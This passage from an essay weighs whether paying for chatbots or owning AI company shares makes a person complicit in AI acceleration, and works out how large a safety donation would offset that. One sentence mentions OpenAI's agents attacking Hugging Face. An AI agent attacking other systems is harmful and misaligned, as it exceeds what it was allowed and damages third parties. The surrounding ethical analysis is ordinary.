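The stranger's claim has a tiny probability because it is far-fetched, whereas her 8 in a trillion is so small only because so many others are paying too. She may think, as many informed people do, that AI has a several per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Someone can therefore dismiss the stranger's claim and still take her figure seriously.

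A better reason for doubt is that her subscription also has a tiny chance of doing good. A lesson that she plans with Claude might lead a pupil to work on AI safety ten years later. If she counts the harm from her $20 but not the possible benefit from the lesson, she biases the result. The payment's effect is easier to trace, through accounts and contracts, while the pupil's story is mostly imagined. But she doesn't know whether acceleration does more harm than good, and that is a stronger reason to distrust the calculation than how small the chance is.

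### Helping without making a difference

Someone who rejects all such calculations can still reject the inefficacy objection by denying premise 1, that she has a reason to stop paying only if stopping would reduce the harm. Nefsky denies this premise. Nefsky suggests that many people who planned to vote for Hillary Clinton in 2016 weren't imagining that one vote would decide the election. They thought voting would make some progress towards electing her, and Nefsky thinks they were right.

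*The problem of collective impact* (Asker, 2023) sets out two conditions in Nefsky's account. Cancelling could help to slow AI down if AI might fail to slow down partly because too few people cancel, and might slow down partly because enough people do. While both outcomes remain possible, the teacher has a reason to cancel, even if her own cancellation won't change the result.

The conditions rule out some useless contributions. Asker imagines passengers scooping water out of a sinking ship that has automatic pumps. If the pumps are certain to start in time, the passengers aren't helping to save the ship. Similarly, customers who cancel wouldn't be helping if investors were certain to replace every dollar the customers withheld. That seems unlikely for OpenAI, whose investors are counting on future customers, so cancelling could help on Nefsky's account.

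It's less clear how strong a reason this gives her. Asker argues that the account fails by Nefsky's own standards, which include finding, in all the cases that matter, a reason that a minor convenience couldn't easily outweigh. That is hard to do in the teacher's case. It's possible that enough people will cancel to slow AI down, but a bare possibility may not justify giving up a tool that saves her hours of work. Hindriks, in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, argues that people are obliged to contribute only if they can raise the chance of success "to an appropriate extent", which again raises the question of how small a chance is worth acting on.

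Nefsky thinks people must act on such a reason to hold back often enough over time, but not every time, and so agrees with Sinnott-Armstrong that one Sunday drive need not be wrong. By the same reasoning, the teacher could pay for Claude during a busy term and cancel it for the summer. Schwarz (2025), in *The inefficacy objection and new ethical veganism*, suggests that replies to the inefficacy objection may do more to show that being vegan is morally good than that it is obligatory. If the same holds for chatbots, it would be good for the teacher to cancel, but not necessarily wrong to keep paying.

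## Complicity, and how a customer differs from an owner

The cook would pour his oil down the drain whether or not the waiter kept watch, and on most nights no inspector comes. The waiter still seems partly responsible for the dumping. If so, the teacher might share responsibility for AI acceleration even if her money doesn't speed up AI at all. Two philosophical accounts of complicity explain how, but they treat customers and shareholders differently. Both apply only if the people running AI companies are doing wrong, which we will assume for now.

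### Taking part in a collective act

Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) starts with ordinary people's links to distant wrongs, such as buying a table made of wood from a defoliated rainforest or owning stock in a company that does business in a country that jails dissenters. One person rarely makes any difference to such wrongs. Kutz worries that if people were responsible only for the differences they made, nobody would be responsible for some of the worst things groups do.

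*Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) explains Kutz's alternative, which is that a person is accountable for what a group does if she intentionally takes part, regardless of how much difference she makes. Taking part means acting with a shared goal in mind. If one friend buys wine for a picnic and another buys cheese, each can say "we had a picnic", and the goal explains what each of them bought. The participants don't have to like the goal. Kutz describes an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them end up in land mines. The engineer keeps working with the company despite any doubts about its aims, and Kutz considers him complicit.

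The teacher's subscription is hard to describe this way. She pays OpenAI for lesson plans much as she would pay a plumber to mend a pipe, and she isn't doing her part in building the next model. So Kutz's principle barely applies to her, even though one of his opening examples is a purchase. It does apply to customers who pay Anthropic because they want a careful company to win. They are trying to help the company succeed, and if its work is wrong, they are more involved in it than someone who only wanted a chatbot.

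Kutz does count shareholders as participants. But according to *Does Kutz's Theory of Joint Action Attribute Responsibility to Shareowners* (Smith 2014), he thinks they do nothing wrong by buying stock and don't deserve blame. If the company causes an accident and can't pay for the damage, however, he thinks they should pay, each in proportion to the shares they hold. On this view, if the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had done more damage than OpenAI could afford to repair, OpenAI's shareholders would owe the rest.

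This kind of responsibility fits a case where a company is hacked better than it fits extinction, which would leave nobody to compensate. Kutz was also writing about accidents, whereas people who object to AI acceleration object to something the companies do on purpose. It is harder to say that someone who knowingly helps fund that plan has done nothing wrong.

Smith replies to Kutz that most shareholders take part in the stock market rather than in any particular company. They want a profit, they often sell quickly, and many of them own shares only through a fund. In her view, they are responsible for what they gain from a company's wrongdoing and should help to put it right, but they aren't responsible for the wrongdoing itself. This view fits the teacher's index fund, which would hold Nvidia whatever the company made. It fits less well if she orders ten Anthropic shares because she has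 read about its models and expects them to succeed, since she couldn't explain that purchase without mentioning the company's plans.

Intentions are also easy to misdescribe. Kutz imagines Miriam, a pacifist who does research in a university lab funded by the US Defense Department. Her research will probably be used in weapons, but she says that she only works in the lab. Kutz thinks she couldn't keep believing this, given what she does. Pauer-Studer answers that some people are good enough at deceiving themselves to keep believing it, and would instead ask whether a person's account of her work makes sense given the aims and rules of her organisation.

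By that test, an engineer at Anthropic can't say that he only writes software, because his job exists to produce AI progress. A teacher who uses Claude can say that she only plans lessons, because teaching has its own aims. Pauer-Studer writes about professional roles, and being a shareholder isn't one. Still, it would be odd for the teacher to buy Anthropic shares and say she wanted no part in the company's growth.

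### Contribution, knowledge and shared purpose

Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* that a person is complicit if she voluntarily does something that contributes to someone else's wrongdoing, and she knows that it does or is to blame for not knowing. On their account, she doesn't have to join a group or share its goal, so a customer can be complicit as easily as an investor.

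A contribution that only might matter is enough for complicity. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, gives the example of a back-up assassin who never fires because the first assassin hits the target. He still contributes, because the first could have missed. The threshold argument suggests that a subscriber is in a similar position, since her payment could be the one that raises revenue enough for a company to order more chips.

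The summary gives this formula for how much blame a complicit person deserves:

Blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

B is the badness of the wrong, C is the size of the person's contribution, and S is how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. R is her responsibility for her own act. It depends on how free she was to refuse, and on whether she knew, or should have known, that she was contributing to something wrong. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the formula shows how they are meant to combine. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a great deal, but R is zero, so he isn't to blame. Someone who doesn't share the wrongdoer's purpose at all can still be to blame through the first half of the formula. And because C doesn't appear in the second half, someone who contributes almost nothing can be to blame for wanting the wrong to succeed. (B doesn't appear there either,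 which is strange, since it is surely worse to share a murderer's purpose than a shoplifter's.)

If everyone's money is in the same company, B is the same for all of them. The other factors differ:

| | Contribution | Freedom to refuse | Knowledge | Shared purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | Pays the company every month | High, unless her work requires the product | Knows which company she is paying | Wants a service |
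| Buyer of new shares | Pays the company once, though someone else would probably have bought the shares | High | Can read a prospectus that sets out plans and risks | Gains if the company grows |
| Holder of existing shares | Small, through the share price | High | Chose the company by name | Gains if the company grows |
| Index-fund saver | Small, and mostly when she adds money | Sometimes low | May not know what the fund holds | Gains if the whole market grows |

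The last column shows what each person wants, which is only part of what Lepora and Goodin mean by sharing a purpose. They also mean approving of the wrong itself. A shareholder can want her shares to rise without wanting AI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it. But if thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus correctly, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up AI research. An investor who knows this and hopes the plan works shares much of the purpose that critics object to. So does a customer who is eager for the next model, even though she has no money invested in it.

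### Acting on a shareholder's behalf

There is another argument that applies to owners and not to customers. Bruce Langtry, in *The Ethics of Shareholding*, an address he gave to Australian ethicists in 2001, points out that an agent can act on someone's behalf without her approving the details. If Alice asks Beryl to buy her a luxury car and Beryl chooses a Jaguar, Beryl has bought the Jaguar on Alice's behalf. In Langtry's view, a company's directors are in a similar position, because they get their authority from the shareholders. His argument runs:

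1. It is generally wrong to let people keep doing wrong on your behalf if you can prevent this without violating their rights.
2. A company pursues its mission on behalf of each shareholder.
3. A small shareholder can't stop the company from doing wrong, but she can stop it from doing wrong on her behalf by not owning its shares.
4. So it is wrong to buy shares in a company that keeps doing wrong, unless you are able and willing to stop it.

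This holds whether or not the purchase has any effect. Langtry also doubts that the teacher could buy the shares and then stop the board from acting for her by writing to say that it doesn't. The directors act for every shareholder, which would include her.

When a teacher with a subscription asks Claude for a lesson plan, Claude writes it on her behalf, but her subscription doesn't mean that Anthropic is acting for her when it trains its next model.

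Sandbu (2012), in *Stakeholder Duties*, reaches a similar view using the example of a burglar who needs money for lock picks and silent shoes. An investor who lends him the money at interest, or provides it in return for the loot, seems to share responsibility for the burglaries. But suppose the burglar instead raises the money by selling thousands of tiny, tradable stakes. Then no single investor makes the burglaries possible, and many of them hope to profit only by reselling. Sandbu thinks that if there is still something wrong with buying a stake, it is that the burglar commits the burglaries on the investor's behalf.

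He concludes that shareholders are generally complicit in what a company does and that bondholders are much less so, because a lender has only a contract with the company. This is awkward for anyone who cares about effects, because an ordinary saver probably funds less AI by buying shares than by buying bonds.

Anthropic is also a hard case for Langtry's second premise. He argues that directors act for shareholders partly because shareholders elect and can remove them. At Anthropic, the founders and an independent trust hold most of the power, so someone with ten shares has almost no say. Sandbu could answer that people can hand over a decision completely. He borrows the example of a couple who have agreed to go on holiday wherever the wife decides. The husband is committed to the trip even though he had no part in choosing the destination.

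A teacher with ten shares seems less responsible than a founder. Limited liability normally protects shareholders from having to pay for wrongs their companies commit. Crowe, in *Does Control Make a Difference?*, considers whether it should, and finds that the moral arguments support making some shareholders pay, but not making all of them pay without limit in proportion to their shares.

### Reasons to want AI to arrive sooner

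As a customer, the teacher has what she paid for once the lesson plan is finished. If Anthropic never released another model, she could keep using the current one. A shareholder pays mostly for a legal claim on profits the company hasn't yet made. Suppose the teacher buys ten Anthropic shares for $972, and a proposed law limiting how fast companies can release models would cut their price by 30%. She would lose about $290 if the law passed, so she has a reason to hope it fails, even if she has supported it for years.

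Her index fund gives her a much bigger reason than her subscription does to want to avoid a slowdown. If a slowdown took 10% off the $22,000 of her savings that depends on AI, she would lose $2,200, which is more than nine years of subscription payments. She never chose this exposure, and keeping her money in the fund contributes almost nothing to AI development, but she stands to lose more from a slowdown through the fund than through anything else she owns or buys.

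An investor may vote for the law despite her financial motive to oppose it. That motive matters more for influential people, such as legislators, journalists and AI safety researchers. Investors who plan to give their profits away still have it, because they will have more to give if AI companies do well. Customers who come to depend on a chatbot can acquire a similar motive, but slower releases wouldn't take away anything they already have.

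### The case that customers are more responsible

But customers pay the company, while most people who buy shares pay other investors. INSEAD Knowledge, published by the business school INSEAD, points out that if you sell your shares in the gunmaker Smith & Wesson, somebody else buys them, and Americans buy as many guns as before.

This ignores the effect on the share price, but by the earlier estimates a year of Claude payments still contributes more to AI development (about $88) than buying ten Anthropic shares on the exchange (at most $49). If the size of the contribution is what matters, the teacher should cancel her Claude subscription before she worries about her shares.

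In *The Ethics of Investing*, William Irvine (1987) rejects the view that it is always wrong to invest in an "evil" company. He argues instead that an investor is open to a charge of wrongdoing if the same investment, made by many people, would enable others to do wrong. Irvine calls this the Enablement Principle, according to a reply by Larmer (1997), also titled *The Ethics of Investing*.

Irvine's test avoids the objection that one small investor makes no difference. It counts against buying new AI shares, because large numbers of buyers enable a company to build more. Large numbers of people buying existing shares also help, though less. But large numbers of subscribers also enable a company to build more. If the test is good, it is hard to see why it should apply only to investors, and it gives no reason to be stricter with owners than with customers.

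Sandbu thinks tests of this kind lead to absurd results. People who bought newly issued shares would be more responsible for a company's conduct than those who bought the same shares later from other investors, even if the wrong happened decades after the shares were issued. People who held BP stock long ago would then be more responsible for the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico than those who held it when the spill happened.

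That conclusion does sound absurd for BP, but it is easier to accept for a young AI company. Jaan Tallinn and Anthropic's other 2021 investors helped create a company that now trains frontier models, and they could foresee roughly what it would do. It isn't absurd to hold them more responsible than someone who bought ten shares from another investor last week.

### Profiting from a wrong

The LessWrong investor who sold technology shares didn't expect the sale to change anything. In *Ethical AI investments?*, the investor describes selling after a podcast interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, because "I don't want to invest in the end of humanity". One commenter thought share sales had hardly any effect but still agreed that "choosing to profit from actions that plausibly risk destroying humanity seems wrong".

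It is hard to say why profiting from AI would be wrong. Gaining from something doesn't make a person responsible for it. Sandbu points out that investors in a maker of burglar alarms may profit when burglaries increase, and nobody blames them for the burglaries. Someone who owns shares in a cybersecurity firm may likewise gain when AI agents attack companies.

One explanation, on Smith's view, is that the wrong lies in keeping the money. A woman who discovers that her birthday present was stolen isn't a thief, but she ought to give it back. With AI, it isn't clear who should get the money. Selling the shares doesn't solve this, because the investor keeps any gains up to the sale and a new owner collects the later ones.

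A shareholder also profits from the companies' risk-taking rather than from the end of humanity itself, which would kill her too. She gains if the companies take the risk and disaster either doesn't follow or follows only after she has spent the money. A landlord who saves money by leaving out the fire escapes and never has a fire gains in the same way, and his tenants can reasonably complain that he made money from a risk they ran.

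Another commenter compared owning the shares to voting for Hitler on the grounds that one vote won't decide the election. Someone replied that such a vote does nothing for the voter unless she wants a Nazi government, whereas shares earn money, and the benefit of that money probably outweighs a tiny effect on AI research. This may be right as a comparison of consequences, but it counts the profit in the investor's favour, when the profit is part of what troubled the investor who sold. Most people would also think worse of the voter if somebody had paid her $1,000 for her vote.

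### The "Copenhagen interpretation of ethics"

One commenter thought the investor's worry sounded like the "Copenhagen interpretation of ethics", a joking reference to the special role of observation in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum physics. In the ethical version, people who come into contact with a problem get blamed for it, while those who ignore it don't. Suppose one baker gives his unsold bread to ten hungry families and another throws his away. Neighbours who criticise only the first baker, for not feeding an eleventh family, are following the Copenhagen interpretation of ethics.

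The commenter argued that people blame shareholders for their connection with an AI company but overlook actions with much larger effects, such as buying a computer with an Nvidia chip, which gives Nvidia money.

Someone else replied that this misused the label, which applies when people criticise someone who isn't contributing to a problem, or is even making it a little better. It doesn't cover criticising a person for making a small contribution when she could have made a larger one.

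The reply is correct if owning shares contributes even slightly to AI development, but the charge is stronger if other traders completely undo the effect on the price. In that second case, Lepora and Goodin would say the shareholder isn't complicit, because they distinguish contributing to a wrong from merely associating with the people who commit it. Langtry would say she is, because the company acts on her behalf, which makes her relationship to it more than mere association.

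The reply also doesn't address the commenter's practical point. Someone who sells her Nvidia shares but keeps paying for three chatbots may have ended only the smaller of her two contributions.

### Ignorance

Most investors know little about what their companies do, and many couldn't name them. Sandbu accepts that ignorance is often an adequate defence. Lepora and Goodin are stricter, because they ask whether the person could and should have found out. A saver whose fund holds 500 companies might reasonably never look into most of them. A buyer of Anthropic shares has less excuse, since even a personal-finance column such as Bernard and Lieber's *What to consider before investing in Anthropic* repeats the company's warning that its technology could threaten humanity's existence.

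Someone can know that AI is risky without knowing that speeding it up is wrong. A subscriber who has read Bostrom carefully and concluded that faster AI would save lives isn't avoiding the facts. If she is wrong but couldn't reasonably have been expected to notice her mistake, she isn't to blame on Lepora and Goodin's account. If the teacher thinks there is a 60% chance that acceleration is harmful, she has only part of this excuse, but more of it than someone who is certain of the harm and pays anyway.

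### Lack of alternatives

Smith considers whether people who buy index funds own each company's shares voluntarily, since they can't leave any company out. She discusses Aristotle's strict view that only compulsion or ignorance makes an act involuntary, and nobody is compelled to buy an index fund.

Langtry allows that avoiding a wrong can require too great a sacrifice. In 2001 he saw no shortage of well-behaved companies that offered good returns, but that is harder to say now. If 44% of an S&P 500 fund depends on AI, an investor who avoids all of it gives up nearly half the value of America's largest companies. She can still save in other ways, but she may earn less or take more risk.

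Without her subscription, the teacher would have to plan her lessons without AI, as she did a few years ago. Losing several hours a week would be a real sacrifice, but people often make sacrifices like that for moral reasons. It would be harder to ask the same of a blind colleague who relies on a chatbot to describe worksheets and diagrams.

An employer's demand can also leave someone with little choice. In Lepora and Goodin's framework, an engineer who helps build an oppressive system because she would otherwise lose her job is complicit, but the threat reduces her blame. The teacher's case is much milder. If her head teacher requires her to use Claude, she could lose her job by refusing, and she would prevent only a tiny contribution that the school pays for. The head teacher, who chose the product, is more responsible. But the requirement excuses only the use it covers, so it doesn't excuse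 a second subscription at home.

### Pension funds that members didn't choose

Some savers never made a decision that anyone could criticise. Smith mentions Singapore, which requires citizens to put part of their pay into a government fund that doesn't have to tell them what it owns. She compares their position to acting under duress.

Langtry discusses Australian academics, whose jobs required them to join a particular pension scheme. He thinks that what they would lose by turning down the job can excuse them for joining, but that they may still owe something. A person who misses a wedding because the journey was dangerous did nothing wrong, yet she should apologise and perhaps take the couple out to dinner. A member of a compulsory scheme may similarly have a duty to press the board to screen its investments.

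Many workplace pensions are less strict. They put new members into a default fund but let them switch. If the teacher's plan offers a fund without AI companies at a similar cost, being placed in the default excuses her only until she learns she can leave it.

### Using the product for safety work

A safety researcher who pays for Claude so that she can find out whether it deceives its users can defend the payment as the right thing to do, without pleading ignorance or pressure. Lepora and Goodin allow that contributing to a wrong may be right if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. But they think the contribution is still an evil, even if a lesser one, so on their account the researcher should regard her payment as bad and look for ways to avoid it.

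Bioethics in Brief's *Cooperation with Evil* similarly distinguishes helping a wrongdoer when the helper also has a wrongful intention, which is never justified, from helping without one, which sometimes is. A bus driver can justifiably drive his bus even though he foresees that some passengers are on their way to do harm. Whether such help is justified depends on the good and harm at stake, how close the helper is to the wrong, and whether her example will encourage others to join in.

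The first two points favor the researcher if she can't study Claude without using it and her fee is small. Because the fee is flat, Anthropic receives the same $20 whether she tests the model all month or tests it for an hour and then plans her holiday. The safety work therefore has to be worth the whole $20. If it is, the holiday planning adds only the cost of running the model, which the company pays. An investor can rarely offer the same justification, because owning shares doesn't help anyone test a model.

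Her example may matter more than her fee, especially if she is well known. Colleagues who hear that she pays for Claude may conclude that the company is safe to support, and sign up even though they have no safety work to use it for.

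## How large an offsetting donation would have to be

The teacher might keep paying for Claude and donate to people trying to make AI safer. This is moral offsetting, which means doing or paying for something good to make up for a harm one contributes to. Whether a donation can make up for the harm is a separate moral question, but anyone who wants to try needs to know how much to give.

The offset ratio is the number of dollars donated for each dollar spent on the product. Jeffrey Ladish chose a ratio of 1 to 1 in *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* (2023). In another online discussion, a commenter thought that $10 a year would more than cover a $20 monthly subscription, which is a ratio of 1 to 24. Dickens (2025), in *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?*, built a model of the problem and got two very different answers from it, depending on whether he took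 the mean or the median. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind a chatbot.)

| | Donation per dollar spent | Donation per year for a $20 monthly subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Ladish | $1.00 | $240 |
| Dickens, mean | $0.87 | $209 |
| Dickens, median | $0.06 | $14 |
| Forum commenter | $0.04 | $10 |

### A dollar for every dollar

Ladish expected to spend $480 on ChatGPT Plus over two years, so he decided to donate the same amount. Half was for GovAI, a research centre working on regulation that might give safety researchers more time. The other half was for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had warned about existential risk for years and pressed AI companies to be less reckless.

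Asked why he chose 1 to 1, Ladish said he had no principled reason but thought it was a decent Schelling point, a choice people can settle on without discussion because it stands out. He hoped public commitments like his would help people coordinate, and a round number is easy to copy. He also doubted that rough calculations of the harm would help anyone decide how much to give. His $480 is therefore better understood as a convention than as an estimate of the harm.

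One critic at the time thought that even $480 was too little. The critic argued that safety research was short of ideas, talent and infrastructure rather than money, so a dollar would do more to speed up OpenAI than to help safety researchers. Ladish himself had some evidence for this, because MIRI's staff had told him that a lack of money wasn't holding them back much, though they believed they could use more.

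### Ten dollars a year

The commenter who suggested $10 a year, to be given to a grant-making fund for reducing existential risk, hadn't calculated the figure and didn't intend to. But the commenter did explain how to calculate one:

1. Treat the subscription as if the company had found a $20 bill on the ground.
2. Assume that a given percentage increase in safety spending cancels out the same percentage increase in spending on more capable AI.
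3. Compare the amounts that people now spend on each.

Suppose companies spend $100 billion a year on more capable AI, and safety groups spend $200 million. At that ratio, the teacher would offset her or his $20 a month by donating 4 cents a month, or about 50 cents a year. Donating $10 a year would be about 20 times the amount needed.

The commenter didn't think the size of the donation needed depended much on how likely AI is to kill everyone. If the danger is twice as great, the teacher's payment does twice as much harm, but her donation also does twice as much good. This reasoning holds if the danger is high because too few people are working on it, but if the problem is too hard for money to solve, her donation would do hardly any good and her payment would do just as much harm.

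No evidence supports the second step, and it largely determines the answer. If safety spending had to rise by 30% to cancel a 1% increase in spending on capabilities, the teacher would owe about $15 a year instead of 50 cents. Dickens's model differs from the commenter's method mainly in assuming a multiple of this kind.

### Dickens's model

Dickens thinks revenue speeds up AI by making a company more valuable, so that it can raise more from investors. His model has four inputs:

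Offset ratio = V × F × H ÷ S

V is the amount that a dollar of revenue adds to the company's valuation. F is the fraction of the added valuation that the company raises and spends. S is what all frontier AI companies spend in a year, and H is what safety groups would have to spend to cancel out the harm those companies do. With values from the middle of Dickens's ranges, the calculation goes as follows:

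1. A dollar of revenue adds $7 to the company's valuation, which is typical of start-ups in 2025. Investors had valued Anthropic at 36 times its revenue, but Dickens attributes the excess to their hopes for future products.
2. The company raises and spends 10% of the $7, or 70 cents. Dickens thinks the fraction is between 5% and 20%.
3. AI companies spend $66 billion in 2026, so the 70 cents is about one part in 94 billion of the total.
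4. Cancelling the harm of the whole $66 billion costs about $1.7 billion, and one part in 94 billion of that is just under 2 cents.

The $1.7 billion comes from two guesses. Dickens assumed that the AI safety community was spending between $30 million and $100 million a year, and that 10 to 100 times as much would be enough. The geometric means of those ranges are about $55 million and 32, which he multiplied. He suspects that even 100 times as much technical research wouldn't be enough, but that the money could be enough if some of it went to policy work and to persuading AI companies to spend more on safety. He also admits that money alone can't make AI safe, but assumes that it can because he needs a number for the model.

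Dickens doesn't need to know what share of each dollar goes to research and development. If a company spends 40% of its money on research and development, 40% of the teacher's contribution goes there too, and the two percentages cancel. This shortcut fails if the company splits an extra dollar differently from its average dollar.

The $66 billion figure looks like a mistake. Dickens lists $63 billion that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI raised in 2025, and assumes that these companies do half of the industry's spending and that the money lasts 18 months. That works out to industry spending of $84 billion a year. Using $84 billion instead lowers the offset from 1.8 cents to 1.4 cents.

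A more important omission is the teacher's dollar itself, which the company can also spend. The steps count only the investors' money that the dollar attracts by raising the company's valuation. Including the dollar raises the extra spending from $0.70 to $1.70. With both corrections, the offset is about 3.5 cents per dollar, or $8 a year for the teacher.

### Why the mean is so much higher

Dickens's mean of 87 cents is far higher than 2 or 3.5 cents because of the way his model handles uncertainty. He wrote it in Squiggle, a programming language that calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If someone types "10 to 100", Squiggle creates a lognormal distribution with 90% of its probability between those numbers, according to *Squiggle Functions Reference*. In a lognormal distribution, a value twice the median is as likely as a value half the median. Doubling a number adds more than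 halving it takes away, so the mean is higher than the median, and it gets much higher as the range widens.

Multiplying several uncertain inputs widens the gap further. Suppose two inputs are each equally likely to be a tenth of the best guess, equal to it, or ten times it. Across the nine possible combinations, the median result equals the best guess, but the mean is 13.7 times the best guess. The combination in which both inputs are ten times the best guess accounts for four-fifths of that mean.

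Dickens's mean is 14.5 times his median, a similar gap. For a lognormal distribution, the ratio of mean to median is e^(σ²/2), where σ measures how spread out the results are, so a ratio of 14.5 requires a σ of about 2.3. If the results have roughly this shape, there is a 90% chance that the true offset is between about a tenth of a cent and $2.70 per dollar, and only about one chance in eight that it is above 87 cents.

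The ranges Dickens describes in his text are too narrow to put the mean this far above the median. His ranges for the fraction raised, current safety spending and the multiple needed would make the mean only 1.5 times the median. Letting V vary from $1 to $36 raises that to 2.7 times. His code must therefore allow more extreme values for at least one input, and the 87-cent figure depends heavily on those extremes.

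The mean is also probably the wrong figure to use. Suppose AI companies spend $100 billion, and cancelling the harm costs either $1 billion or $100 billion, with equal probability. If the teacher adds $1 to company spending, she owes either 1 cent or $1, and the mean is 50.5 cents. But suppose she gives only 2 cents. She does twice as much good as harm if the cost is $1 billion, and cancels 2% of the harm if it is $100 billion, so on average she does slightly more good than harm.

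She needs to give only 2 cents for the expected good to equal the expected harm, but $1 to be sure of covering the harm. The mean of 50.5 cents is what she would pay on average if she could find out which case was true before paying the exact amount, which nobody can do. Dickens's 87 cents has the same problem. He rounded it up and decided to give $1 for every $1 he spends on Claude, though he remained unsure whether offsetting makes sense.

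### Current spending on AI safety

Dickens's estimate of safety spending, $30 million to $100 million a year, was probably too low even when he made it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund alone, which gives away mostly Jaan Tallinn's money, granted about $29.5 million for AI safety in its 2025 round (86% of a total of $34.33 million, according to Longterm Wiki).

EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* gives estimates for the whole field:

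| Source of money | Safety spending per year |
|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | $400–700 million |
| Philanthropists | $150–250 million |
| Governments | $100–200 million |
| Universities | $50–100 million |
| Total | $700 million–1.25 billion |

These figures are rough and come from a wiki. It is also unclear what counts as safety research, because AI companies include some work that also makes their products more useful. The philanthropic figure is the most relevant to the teacher, because her donation would go to the kind of group that philanthropists fund.

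Such groups can still run short of money. In December 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, hoping to raise $6 million. It received $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). The $1.8 million equals about 7,500 donations of $240, so people giving on Ladish's scale can supply a noticeable part of such a group's budget.

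MIRI later received $10 million in a single donation, which complicates the teacher's calculation. Small donors are replaceable in much the same way as small investors. If a large donor tops up whatever a group lacks, the teacher's $240 may only leave that donor with $240 more to spend on something else, which may or may not be AI safety.

### The same sum with 2026 figures

AI companies now spend far more than Dickens expected. Judging by their revenues and operating losses, OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $38 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is a rate of $154 billion a year, and if they account for half of the industry's spending, the total is about $300 billion a year.

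The link between revenue and fundraising has changed less. At its offer price, Anthropic was worth about 20 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, and it sold new shares equal to about 5.7% of its equity. On those figures, a dollar of revenue brings in $1.14 from investors, compared with Dickens's 70 cents. But the multiple depends heavily on the period. *We Are All Junior Talent Now* puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, and the same offer price valued the company at about 43 times that revenue, annualised. Since nobody knows how much of the price is due to current revenue, Dickens's $7 and 10% are still reasonable middle values.

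If philanthropists spend between $150 million and $250 million on safety, and 10 to 100 times as much would be enough, the middle estimate of H is about $6.1 billion. Counting the payment itself, the offset is:

($1 + $7 × 0.10) × $6.1 billion ÷ $300 billion = about $0.035

This happens to match the corrected 2025 result, because the estimates of industry spending and safety spending have both risen by a factor of about 3.5. The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

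| Input changed | Range | Donation per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of added valuation raised and spent | 5% to 20% | 2.8 to 4.9 cents |
| Valuation added by a dollar of revenue | $0 to $36 | 2.0 to 9.4 cents |
| Industry spending | $750 billion to $154 billion | 1.4 to 6.8 cents |
| Cost of cancelling the harm | $1.5 billion to $25 billion | 0.9 to 14 cents |

(The $750 billion is what Goldman Sachs expected the five largest data-centre operators to invest in 2026, much of it for purposes other than frontier AI.)

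The size of the offset depends most on the cost of cancelling the harm, and the real range of that cost is wider than the table shows. Dickens writes that he has "no clue" what it is. If current spending includes safety work inside companies, governments and universities, the middle estimate of the cost rises to about $30 billion and the offset to 17 cents. An older calculation in a forum comment used a 2017 estimate that $10 million would remove 1% of the risk from AI. At that rate, removing all of it would cost $1 billion, and the offset would be about half a cent. But the first 1% of a risk is usually the cheapest to remove, so $1 billion is probably far too low.

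It's also strange that Dickens ties the cost of cancelling the harm to what safety groups already spend. If their budgets doubled, the teacher would have to give twice as much, even though others would be doing more of the work. Tying the cost to how fast companies are advancing might make more sense, but there's even less evidence about that relationship.

The published ratio of 1 to 1 is correct if cancelling the harm costs about $176 billion a year, roughly 900 times what philanthropists now spend. Safety groups couldn't find enough qualified people to spend nearly that much. The published ratio of 1 to 24 is correct if the cost is about $7.4 billion a year, which is close to the middle estimate. The commenter's figure, given without doing the calculation, was therefore closer to its result than Dickens's mean was. On the evidence available, $10 a year is a defensible guess for a $20 monthly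 subscription. Giving $240 a year allows a wide margin in case safety work is much less effective than Dickens hopes.

These ratios apply to one donor acting alone. If each of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million paying customers gave $10 a year, they would donate $1 billion, or between four and seven times what philanthropists now spend on AI safety. If each matched a $20-a-month subscription 1 to 1, they would donate $24 billion a year. The best projects would be fully funded long before that, and each further dollar would do less good.

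### Offsetting an investment

An investor can use the same figures. On the 2026 estimates, offsetting each dollar that AI companies spend costs about 2 cents. If the teacher buys ten existing Anthropic shares for $972, the effect on the share price lets the company raise at most $49 more, so she owes about $1. If she buys ten new shares for $830 and nobody else would have bought them, she owes about $17.

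These amounts are tiny compared with what the shares might earn or lose. Some people conclude that investors who worry about AI should own AI shares and give away part of the profit. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, made this case in an online discussion. It runs:

1. Over the next couple of years, Nvidia will put about $2 trillion into building AI infrastructure if nobody pauses AI, and about $1 trillion if there is a pause. (In reality, Nvidia's customers do most of the spending.)
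2. If AI looks unacceptably dangerous, there is at least a 2.5% chance that METR contributes substantially to a pause, and its share of the credit would be about 10%.
3. METR's expected effect is therefore 2.5% × 10% × $1 trillion = $2.5 billion less spending.
4. Another $50 million would double METR's effect, so each dollar donated prevents $50 of spending.
5. Someone who invests $5 billion in Nvidia, half of which pays for new infrastructure, adds $2.5 billion of spending. A donation of $50 million, or 1% of the investment, cancels it.

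The investor more than offsets the harm of her investment if Nvidia's shares return more than 1% above the alternative and she donates the extra. The METR employee pointed out that the shares had beaten the S&P 500 by about 500% over five years.

The multiplication is right, but the fifth step overstates the investor's effect by assuming that each dollar invested raises 50 cents for the company. By the earlier estimates, buying existing shares raises at most about 5 cents per dollar for a company that issues 5% more stock. The $5 billion would then add $250 million of spending, and a donation of $5 million, or 0.1% of the investment, would offset it.

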